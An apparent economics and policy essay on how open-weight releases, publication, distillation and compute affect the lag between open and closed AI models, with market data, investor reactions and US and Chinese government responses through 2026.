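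DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made public a kind of method that OpenAI, then the leader, had kept secret. OpenAI had launched o1-preview in September 2024. That model worked through a problem in many steps before answering, but OpenAI hadn't explained how it trained it. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper on its training, in which the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a later account that put the computing cost of this stage at about $294,000. R1's licence let anyone train other models on its outputs. DeepSeek said in its paper that it meant the release to support the research community. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that secrecy protects a company only for a while, and that its lasting advantage is its team.

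OpenAI returned to releasing open weights in August 2025 with two models called gpt-oss. It said they would help people and organisations with little money, and would spread AI built in the United States. The larger model scored 141 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed, scored 150. Alibaba had already released the weights of a model that scored 146. These scores have wide margins of error, but OpenAI seems to have given its closest rivals little that they couldn't already download.

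Google, whose researchers had published the transformer, also became more careful about what it released. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had tightened its internal approval process. Google DeepMind replied that its researchers would still be able to publish under the changes. Most estimates put the closest followers less than six months behind, so they may already know much of what a delayed paper contains when it comes out.

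Xu and colleagues describe how Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 through its own apps and a paid service, without releasing the weights. Zuckerberg had written the year before that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Meta planned to offer open versions "eventually".

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to sell access for 11 days before releasing the weights. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, gave a safety reason for delaying the weights of its GLM-5.3 that summer. The model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Z.ai let selected security partners test it first. This resembles the early access for defenders in Landolt and colleagues' model, except that the weights were due about two weeks after launch rather than months.

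In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records how well its successive base models predicted unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Rivals can use it to judge how fast OpenAI is improving, but not to learn how OpenAI achieves the improvement. It therefore resembles the announcements of progress that help the leader in Fudenberg and colleagues' model of a patent race.

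### How far behind the best open model is

Most measures of the lag count the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's score on a test. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. The forward-looking gap, the time a follower still needs to reach today's frontier, is harder to estimate because it depends on future computing power, staff and research.

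Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the backward-looking gap on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so the date of the measurement matters. Raschka's figures for several models on the day their weights came out show no steady trend:

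| Open-weight model | Year | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 71 days |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 2026 | 175 days |

Epoch AI avoids the problem of choosing a date by averaging the lag on every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, which gives four months. But it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better, because small differences in score could be due to chance. If the open model had to score higher, the average would be six months. Raschka's rule is closer to this stricter one, so under similar rules the two results are about three months apart. The two measurements cover different months and use different tests, and either could explain the difference.

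The choice of tests can even change the direction of the trend. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026), who founded the AI company Doubleword, found that open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin extended the trend line, which reached zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin also doubted the projection and repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, where the average lag had stayed just under five months throughout. On coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests they had slipped a little further back.

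Mozilla estimated the lag between open and closed models differently, using the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. It found a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' task length grew 1.74-fold in that time, a pace that doubles it every five and a half months. If it doubled every three months instead, the same 4.4-month lag would leave closed models able to do tasks 2.8 times as long as open models could. Mozilla found that open models were improving faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, so the lag would shrink if that continued.

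Developers also choose which scores to report. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, the model looked about two months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's own set, which it had fixed in advance, the model was about eight months behind. The two sets differed most on tests whose questions weren't public:

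| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly secret) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another language (secret) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

Training a model on material that resembles a public test can raise its score on that test more than it improves the model's general ability. Developers of closed models do this too, but Epoch AI cites evidence that open models fall further behind closed ones on private tests. It says its four-month estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

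Open models lag further behind closed ones in cybersecurity than on most general indexes. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the previous version, GLM-5.2, four months behind on 70 short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months, so the lag seemed to be shrinking. But the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were from before April 2026, when closed models made one of the largest jumps AISI had recorded.

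General benchmark scores can be a misleading guide to a model's cyber abilities, as Kimi K3 shows. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks ten weeks later, and takes this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But those weren't mainly cyber benchmarks. When UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities, it performed significantly below the newest closed models. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It also produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the American models produced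 them in 20. Its general scores therefore don't contradict Amodei's estimate.

### Models that have not come out yet

All these measures count from a model's release, not its completion. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), published in his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. He thinks this difference is probably the largest reason Chinese laboratories seem to stay so close to the frontier.

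Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January, tests it for three months and releases it on 1 April. A follower finishes an equally good model on 24 June and releases it on 1 July. The public lag is three months, but the follower finished almost six months after the leader. If the leader had skipped its tests, the public lag would have been six months, even though neither company's research would have gone any faster. A small public lag may therefore partly reflect the leader's caution.

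Some closed models are never sold, and others are available only to selected customers. Epoch AI can score a model only if enough public results exist for it, so its index may miss the strongest models. Developers may also use these restricted models in their own research, which would help them stay ahead even if the gap in public results didn't change.

### What GPT-3's imitators gained

To find out how much publication helps followers catch up, we need to know what they would have done without it. Cottier's study of GPT-3 is one of the few to estimate this, though only roughly.

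EleutherAI worked on GPT-NeoX-20B, its imitation of GPT-3, from December 2020 to February 2022, mostly with part-time volunteers. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, and Cottier guessed that using them saved EleutherAI about two weeks, with a range of zero to six weeks. OpenAI hadn't published its training data or the code for preparing it, which probably delayed EleutherAI by four weeks. Cottier attributed a further two months to the missing training code, so full publication might have shortened the 14-month project by about three months. The model would still have had only about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

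Publication mattered less for a better-funded follower. Cottier estimated that the computing for OPT-175B, Meta's full-sized imitation of GPT-3, cost about $6 million, and that GPT-3's published hyperparameters would save a project like this about $440,000. The help Meta got from another follower was also modest. It used part of a dataset that EleutherAI had built and published, which may have saved it more than a week.

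Meta released the open weights of OPT-175B about two years after GPT-3, too late to help the leading developers much, because Google and DeepMind had already trained better models. Cottier thought that training code published after such a delay would speed up the top developers' future models by no more than a month. The weights were more useful to researchers who wanted to study or adapt a large model, but Cottier expected even this use to speed up progress on applications by only about two weeks.

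Followers now catch up much faster, even when the leader publishes less. OpenAI described GPT-3's method in a long paper, and the first open model of the same size took two years. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, and R1 matched o1-preview's score in 130 days by Raschka's measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar pattern across three periods, which it calls early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In each, a closed developer made an advance, others worked out how to reproduce it, and open models caught up in about half the time they had taken in the period before. The researchers chose the models and benchmarks for each period themselves, and three periods are too few to establish a trend. But if followers had depended mainly on the leaders' papers, catching up should have slowed after 2023.

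### Copying a model's outputs

Distillation could explain some of this, because a follower can learn from a closed model without knowing how its developer built it. Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic concluded that the three companies' fast progress depended "in significant part" on American models. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek to a US House committee, according to Just Security.

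Lambert disputes how much this mattered. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax could have yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens (words or parts of words), enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training. By comparison, Lambert and colleagues used about 20 billion such tokens to train an open model called Olmo 3. But Lambert doubts that anyone could say how many months the developers gained, because text from a stronger model sometimes makes the model trained on it worse.

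Experiments in training one model on the output of others show large gains on some tasks and small ones on others. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on worked solutions written by GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The Llama model's score on primary-school word problems rose from 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training only on questions and final answers raised it to just 3%, so most of the gain came from the written steps. On harder competition problems, the model scored between 12% and 16% after training on worked solutions, against 11% with answers alone. A large Chinese model starts from a much higher level, so its gains could be quite different.

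Distillation also replaces less of the work than it used to. The best models now learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which they try tasks and receive rewards, and a developer can't substitute another model's attempts for its own model's. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes training on another model's answers as the start of a long process, useful mainly when a model moves into an unfamiliar subject. The strongest model is often not the best one to learn from. Lambert also thinks Kimi K3 came out too soon after Claude Fable 5 to have learned from it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that Chinese laboratories would not slow down much if they lost access to American models.

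Epoch AI thinks distillation contributes more. It roughly estimates that training on a stronger model's outputs could let a developer reach nearly the same broad ability with several times less computing power. The saving shrinks as the copy gets smaller. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen models on R1's outputs. On a hard mathematics test where R1 scored 80%, the largest of these Qwen models scored 73% and the smallest 29%. Distillation is therefore a serious rival explanation for part of the catching up, but probably not all of it.

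Publication can also allow developers to train on a competitor's outputs. American developers forbid competitors to do this with their closed models, whereas R1's licence allows it. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to begin one stage of training its Inkling model. Here, releasing weights helped a competitor in another country build a new model, a larger effect than Cottier found for the open copies of GPT-3.

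### Chips, staff and independent discovery

Differences in computing power help explain why followers stay behind, but they explain less about how followers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Yet on Epoch's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 GPT-5 scored less than six months earlier. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one eleventh of the computing power in Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Better methods and data must have made up most of the difference, but they could have come from papers, distillation, new staff or Moonshot's own research.

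People who change jobs take knowledge with them, though nobody has measured how much. They move in both directions between leaders and followers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the leaders can attract people who have learned from followers' work. Suppliers can also spread knowledge. Lambert reports that American companies sell training tasks to Chinese developers, who may be buying many of the same tasks as American laboratories.

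Sometimes a follower needs little more than proof that something works. After DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1's release. Google and DeepMind got the same kind of proof from GPT-3, and a company can hardly avoid providing it if it wants to sell the product.

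Followers still have to do a lot of work themselves. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so other people's results haven't saved them from having to find out what works. This fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that firms need to do their own research to make use of outside knowledge. Even a follower that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would have made further progress by then.

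Publication's influence is clearest today among the followers. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 describes an architecture similar to that of V3, which DeepSeek had published seven months earlier. Many developers have also adopted a reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek published in 2024. The leaders can read these papers too, so the exchange may not narrow the gap between them and the followers. It probably does more to keep the followers close to each other.

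### Why openness and a small gap go together

Even if laboratories with open models caught up faster than others, their openness might not be the reason. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, followers gain most from opening their models, and developers' choices since 2023 largely fit that result. Meta released Llama 2 openly when it was 13 points behind GPT-4 on Epoch's index. It kept Muse Spark closed when that model scored 155, within three points of the best model at the time. Two weeks after Muse Spark's launch, the best open model scored 152. Alibaba has given away many of its Qwen models but sold its largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a service.

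Followers also copy each other's release policies. According to Epoch AI, Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Earlier, the developers of OPT-175B and BLOOM, two open imitations of GPT-3, said they were responding to the leaders' secrecy. Secrecy among leaders can therefore make followers more open. Someone who later compared leaders with followers would see that the followers were open and catching up, and might wrongly conclude that openness had caused the catching up.

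A small gap can also cause openness. Zuckerberg's argument that a developer loses little by giving away one model makes sense only if rivals have models that are nearly as good. If followers catch up by other means and then publish because they think they have little to lose, openness will increase as the gap shrinks, even if publishing has no effect on the gap.

The open-weight lag also has the problem of changing whenever a developer changes its release policy. Suppose A's closed model scores 100, B's closed model scores 95, and C's open model scores 85. The gap between the best closed and best open models is 15 points. If B releases its weights, the gap falls to 5 points, although nobody has built a better model. If B later closes its next model, the gap widens again. Meta had led open releases, but it kept Muse Spark closed, so its best model no longer counted as open, even though no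 follower had become weaker.

This also limits what we can learn from the steadiness of the lag, which Epoch AI estimated at an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The leaders published much less in 2026 than they had before GPT-4, so their papers can't have been the only thing keeping followers close. But followers' own publications, distillation, or an increase in the number of companies with enough chips to compete could have taken the place of those papers.

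Better data could help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would need to track every developer's best model, open or closed, so that they didn't mistake a change in release policy for a change in ability. They would also need to know when developers finished their models. Companies could give those dates to an auditor without making them public.

Researchers could then compare advances that the leader published with similar ones that it kept secret, and measure how long each follower took to use them. Google DeepMind's reported six-month delay offers a possible natural experiment. If rivals took longer to adopt its "strategic" ideas after the change, but adopted its other ideas as quickly as before, the delay would be a likely cause. Google DeepMind chose which papers to hold back, but researchers could compare each group of papers with earlier ones of the same kind, as in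 the studies of the 1999 patent act.

To test how much distillation helps, a developer could train the same model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once without. It would also suggest distillation had mattered if MiniMax's progress slowed after Anthropic closed MiniMax's accounts, while companies that had never relied on Claude kept their pace. This comparison would work only if MiniMax didn't switch to another model, and an open one would now be the easiest replacement.

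## How rivals, investors and governments responded to open models

Open models have stayed within months of the best closed ones. A closed developer could respond by spending more to stay ahead, or decide that a lead is no longer worth the money. The most detailed data on this come from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, in which Yukun Zhang, Tianyang Zhang and Qiqi Xu measured how fast AI models lose their customers.

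### How long a new model keeps its customers

Their sales data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from almost every developer and can switch between them by changing one line of code. The data show the usage and price of 358 models from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026, with each release counted as a separate model. The researchers estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores.

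Frontier models here are those whose capability was in the top tenth of models on sale when they came out. After about a month on the market, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks. A year later it had about 4% of that share left. The decline was fastest in programming, where models lost half their share in nine weeks. In role-play this took seven months, and in translation their share did not decline.

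The models hadn't changed, and their prices rarely did. To find out where the lost share went, Zhang and colleagues looked at models at least 26 weeks old whose prices had stayed the same. They assumed these models' own appeal was constant, so any fall in their share reflected how strongly alternatives attracted customers. They then divided that attraction among the models whose share had grown. Newer models from rival developers accounted for about four fifths of the loss. The developer's own newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, and price changes had almost no effect.

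These measurements depend on that assumption and on a small sample. Only 28 frontier models stayed on sale long enough for the full calculation, and a different definition of "frontier" lowers the rivals' part from four fifths to two thirds. "Rivals" also includes closed developers, so the four-fifths figure doesn't show how much open models took. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and a bank with a long contract would probably move more slowly.

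A model can also lose market share without losing much revenue. OpenRouter's revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the model's revenue fell by only 8%. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. A developer can therefore lose its lead quickly and still have good reason to invest, as long as the market keeps growing.

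### What a closer open model does to a closed one

The study measures capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the models on sale differ from each other. The frontier advances by about one standard deviation a year. In the study's demand model, an AI model that is one standard deviation more capable than another gets about fifteen times as much use, if the two have the same price and are otherwise alike.

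Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. By the same formula, an open model would get one eighth as much use as an equally priced frontier model at the earlier gap, and about a third as much at the later one.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated what this narrowing would do to closed developers that stopped improving. They express the loss in log points, which describe proportional change. A fall of one log point leaves a developer with 37% of its original share, and a fall of two leaves it with 14%. If all closed developers stood still while open models kept up with the frontier, the yearly loss would be

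sensitivity to capability × open models' share of use × yearly progress

or 2.74 × 0.19 × 1.03, which is roughly 0.53 log points. The narrower gap raises open models' share in the calculation from 19% to 39%, and the loss to 1.09 log points.

| | Open share of use | Yearly loss if all closed developers stand still | Yearly loss if only one stands still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gap narrows | 19% | 0.53 log points (41% of its share) | 2.07 log points (87%) |
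| After the gap narrows | 39% | 1.09 log points (66%) | 2.25 log points (89%) |

The last column matters more for a real developer, because its closed rivals will keep developing models. The 2.25 comes from the same formula, assuming three equal closed developers lose ground together. In that case, the pressure on a developer that stops alone rises by only about 9%, because open models mostly replace pressure that closed rivals were already applying.

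A stronger open model can put more pressure on a closed developer while weakening its incentive to improve. The developer loses more if it doesn't improve its own model, but it also has fewer customers who would benefit from an improvement. In this example, the profit from a small improvement falls by about a fifth if prices don't change. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a good enough free model reduced the value of an upgrade.

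The narrowing of the gap is measured, but the doubling of pressure comes from a simulation, and the sales data don't clearly support it. The 19% is the share outside the main group of paid models, including free services and small models that the researchers couldn't identify. It fell from 27% before May 2025 to 15% afterwards, even though open models were catching up. Paid open models count as ordinary competitors in the data, so this share is a poor measure of customers' use of open models.

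### Falling behind, and answering a rival's release

In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues let developers choose how much to invest. A developer 0.3 standard deviations behind its rivals invested almost nothing, while one 0.3 ahead invested enough to keep up with the frontier. This is because a developer level with its rivals gains more market share by moving ahead than it loses by falling behind. Its share is 27% when level, 46% when 0.3 ahead and 14% when 0.3 behind. It would therefore rather jump ahead or give up than stay level.

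The simulation resembles the patent races in which a follower quits once it is slightly behind. But the best open model was 0.39 behind in 2026, and its competitors had not quit. In the simulation, followers cannot learn from the leader and invest only for revenue. Real followers copy methods and may have government support, so publication could help explain why they keep competing.

Anthropic, which had the highest revenue on the marketplace in 106 of the 116 weeks to May 2026, typically released a frontier model about a week after a rival did. It released eight of the 30 frontier models in that period, and rivals released the other 22, or about one every five weeks. If Anthropic had chosen its dates at random, the typical wait after a rival's release would have been three to four weeks. Eight releases are too few to rule out chance, but the pattern fits a company that keeps finished models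 ready and launches them when a rival does.

In a simulated race between two developers, when releases were cheap, each developer released a model four to six times a year, a month or two after its rival. The leader in the real race may respond sooner simply because it has more rivals. When each release cost 1% to 3% of yearly revenue, the simulation produced no stable pattern.

Releases have also become more frequent. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the most recent of their three eras, compared with averages of 120 and 213 days in the earlier ones. The wait between finishing a model and releasing it may also have shortened. They report that GPT-4 was finished 218 days before its release, while Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 114 days after they assume it finished the related Mythos model, in mid-February 2026. A shorter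 wait could mean less time for safety testing, but this comparison covers only two models and relies on an assumed date.

Frequent releases would make sense even without open models, because leads shrink quickly. Zhang and colleagues examined 47 cases in which a new model improved its developer's position relative to the leading developers. The average lead fell from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. They estimate that a frontier model must be selling at a rate of $0.3 billion to $3 billion a year within a month of launch to pay for its training run. A model that falls short can still be worth the investment, because the developer can reuse much of what it learned for the next one.

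### How investors read two Chinese releases

Share prices also suggest which companies investors expected to lose from open models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, by Marco Taboga of the Bank of Italy, compares the market after R1's release in January 2025 with that around Kimi K3's launch in July 2026.

| Change in price | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
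|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

R1's low price made investors reconsider the demand for chips. A million tokens of its output cost $2.19, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Kimi K3 offered a smaller saving. The same amount of output cost $15, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used many tokens, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less.

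Taboga therefore interprets Kimi K3 as the arrival of another capable supplier, which mainly threatened companies with a similar product and little else to sell, such as Zhipu, which had offered the best open model until then. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open models, but they have other large businesses and lost little. So an open release may intensify competition among followers more than it threatens the leader.

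These price changes don't show what the releases caused. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies in general, and the conflict between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Taboga chose the dates using market commentary, and R1 had been out for four days before its period began. MiniMax and Zhipu had no share price in January 2025, so nobody can tell whether R1 would have hurt them as much.

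Moonshot also hadn't yet released Kimi K3's weights when prices changed in July, so the changes reflect news of the model and a promise to publish it, not anyone's use of the weights.

### Usage, prices and spending afterwards

Use of closed models kept growing after R1. Taboga gives these figures for OpenRouter:

| Week beginning | All models (tokens a week) | Closed models from four US developers | Their share |
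|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) kept almost all their share of the marketplace's tokens in the year after R1. They lost most of it in the next six months, before anyone could download Kimi K3, so neither release by itself can explain much of the fall. The fall in token share also overstates their loss of income, because open models are usually cheaper. Anthropic alone had between a third and two thirds of the marketplace's paid revenue in the period to May 2026.

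R1 didn't start a price war either. Zhang and colleagues found only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models in the eight weeks after R1's release, and five of those were DeepSeek's. The models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's became 9% cheaper on average. Customers got better value mainly because new models offered more for the same money. In the step-by-step model, publication is more likely to speed up progress at the frontier if equally advanced competitors undercut each other until their profits disappear. These prices suggest that competition between AI developers is less fierce, although they are list prices and don't include private discounts.

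Spending on computing also rose. In early February 2025, less than three weeks after R1's release, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were planning a combined $325 billion or so in capital spending for the year. Forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Nvidia took in $44 billion in the three months to April 2025, and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026.

Developers' spending on computing for research is a more direct measure of how intense the race is. Epoch AI figures cited by Zhang and colleagues imply that OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $4 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's from about $1.5 billion to $4.1 billion.

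These increases are evidence that R1 did not persuade the leaders to give up, but they are not evidence that it made them race harder. Companies had planned many of their data centres before R1 came out. Their own sales were growing, and new products such as coding agents used far more computing power for each request. Closed rivals also released many strong models in 2025. All of these figures predate Kimi K3, so they cannot show how it affected spending.

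American companies also released more open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron. Within days of Kimi K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a general index. Anthropic could not have trained the model that quickly, but it could have brought the release forward. Taboga notes speculation that American developers keep finished models in reserve to answer rivals' releases, though no public evidence confirms it. If they do, a follower's release can change when the public gets a model without changing how fast research advances.

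### Washington: keep the weights open, restrict the followers

The US government considered restricting Chinese open models in 2025 but decided against it. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which names companies that American firms often need a licence to supply. The White House also considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who worried about holding back innovation stopped both plans.

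Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the argument over open models. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly training it on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But Kratsios also defended open models and ordinary distillation. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over large-scale covert distillation and said that "open source is not open season on American IP". Both officials objected to Moonshot's alleged covert distillation rather than its plan to publish the weights.

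Companies lobbied on both sides. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter with other technology companies, argued that open-source software had given American engineers a shared foundation to build on. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories, led by Nvidia and Microsoft, presented open models as a way for the United States to keep its technological lead. Both sell computing, so they stand to gain if more people run models. One of Axios's sources said that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. Those laboratories would gain from fewer competitors.

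In August, the White House gave AI companies a plan for testing powerful models before release. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the plan asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. American open models are exempt for now, although the government might include them if they became much more capable. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the plan explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release.

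Exempting open models from the tests could sacrifice caution for speed, especially since nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. But America's best models are closed, so the tests still cover the systems most likely to be dangerous. The White House did not publish the plan, which makes its reasons for the exemption hard to judge.

Washington has since acted more firmly against other ways for Chinese developers to catch up. By mid-October it hadn't put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), but a rule that took effect on 19 November targets their access to chips abroad. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote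 Access* (2026). The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers are also making their models harder to copy. If these measures work, Chinese developers will depend more on what others publish.

### Beijing's support, and whether officials saw a race

Chinese AI developers receive state support whether or not they release their models' weights. Taboga describes government-guided investment funds, public computing centres, and vouchers that reduce what companies pay for computing power and data. These make models cheaper to train. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, argues that China gains influence when foreign users build on its free models and then buy the services around them. That would give a government reason to support openness even if the developer earned little from the model itself.

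Beijing's support for open models may have limits. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover them. A government that thinks its companies are close to the lead has more to lose when foreigners use their work. In Mladenovic and colleagues' model, leading companies keep their AI systems closed for the same reason.

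American officials and advisers talked about open models in terms of winning. TechCentral.ie's *US v China* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief on AI policy and still an outside adviser, used the race to argue against regulation. He criticised what he called "the Kimi Panic" and said the United States would keep winning if it avoided unnecessary rules. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was reportedly considering ways to encourage American companies to release open models. The result would be a race to publish, which could spread knowledge faster without increasing spending on frontier research.

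The official response was not entirely about racing, however. In August, the White House named 15 technologies as critical to national security, and the list did not include open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). Officials treated Kimi K3 as a reason to compete and to restrict rivals, but none of these decisions committed either government to spend more on frontier research because of an open release.

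### Too little investment or too much speed?

Open models may make developers invest more, but economists disagree about whether that would be good. Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI developers invest too little, while Gan concludes from a model of shared danger that they move too fast.

Suppose an improved model would bring its developer an extra $1 billion in profit. By the formulas in Zhang and colleagues' study, users would gain about $667 million more than they pay, and rival closed developers would lose about $493 million in profit. In total, society would gain about $1.17 billion, 17% more than the developer. Some improvements that would benefit society overall would therefore not be profitable enough for a developer to make.

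Open models widen this difference. When a user switches from an open model to a better closed one, the user gains but no closed rival loses a customer. In the calculation where the open share rises to 39%, rivals' lost profit falls from 74% to 51% of the benefit that users don't pay for. Closed developers then account for less of the benefit they create, so their investment falls further short of what would be best for everyone.

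The calculation leaves out any danger from moving faster. Suppose a catastrophe would cost other people $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. If the improvement raised the chance of such a catastrophe by two in a million, the expected harm would be $200 million. That is more than the $174 million by which society's gain exceeded the developer's, so the developer would have too much reason to invest.

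The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Zhang and colleagues' result applies to research that makes AI more useful without making a catastrophe more likely, while Gan's applies to research that becomes safer if developers take more time. In both models, openness can make research less rewarding for a leading developer. The papers differ more on whether this effect is good than on whether it occurs. It is a loss if the research would have been safe and a benefit if slowing down prevents a disaster.
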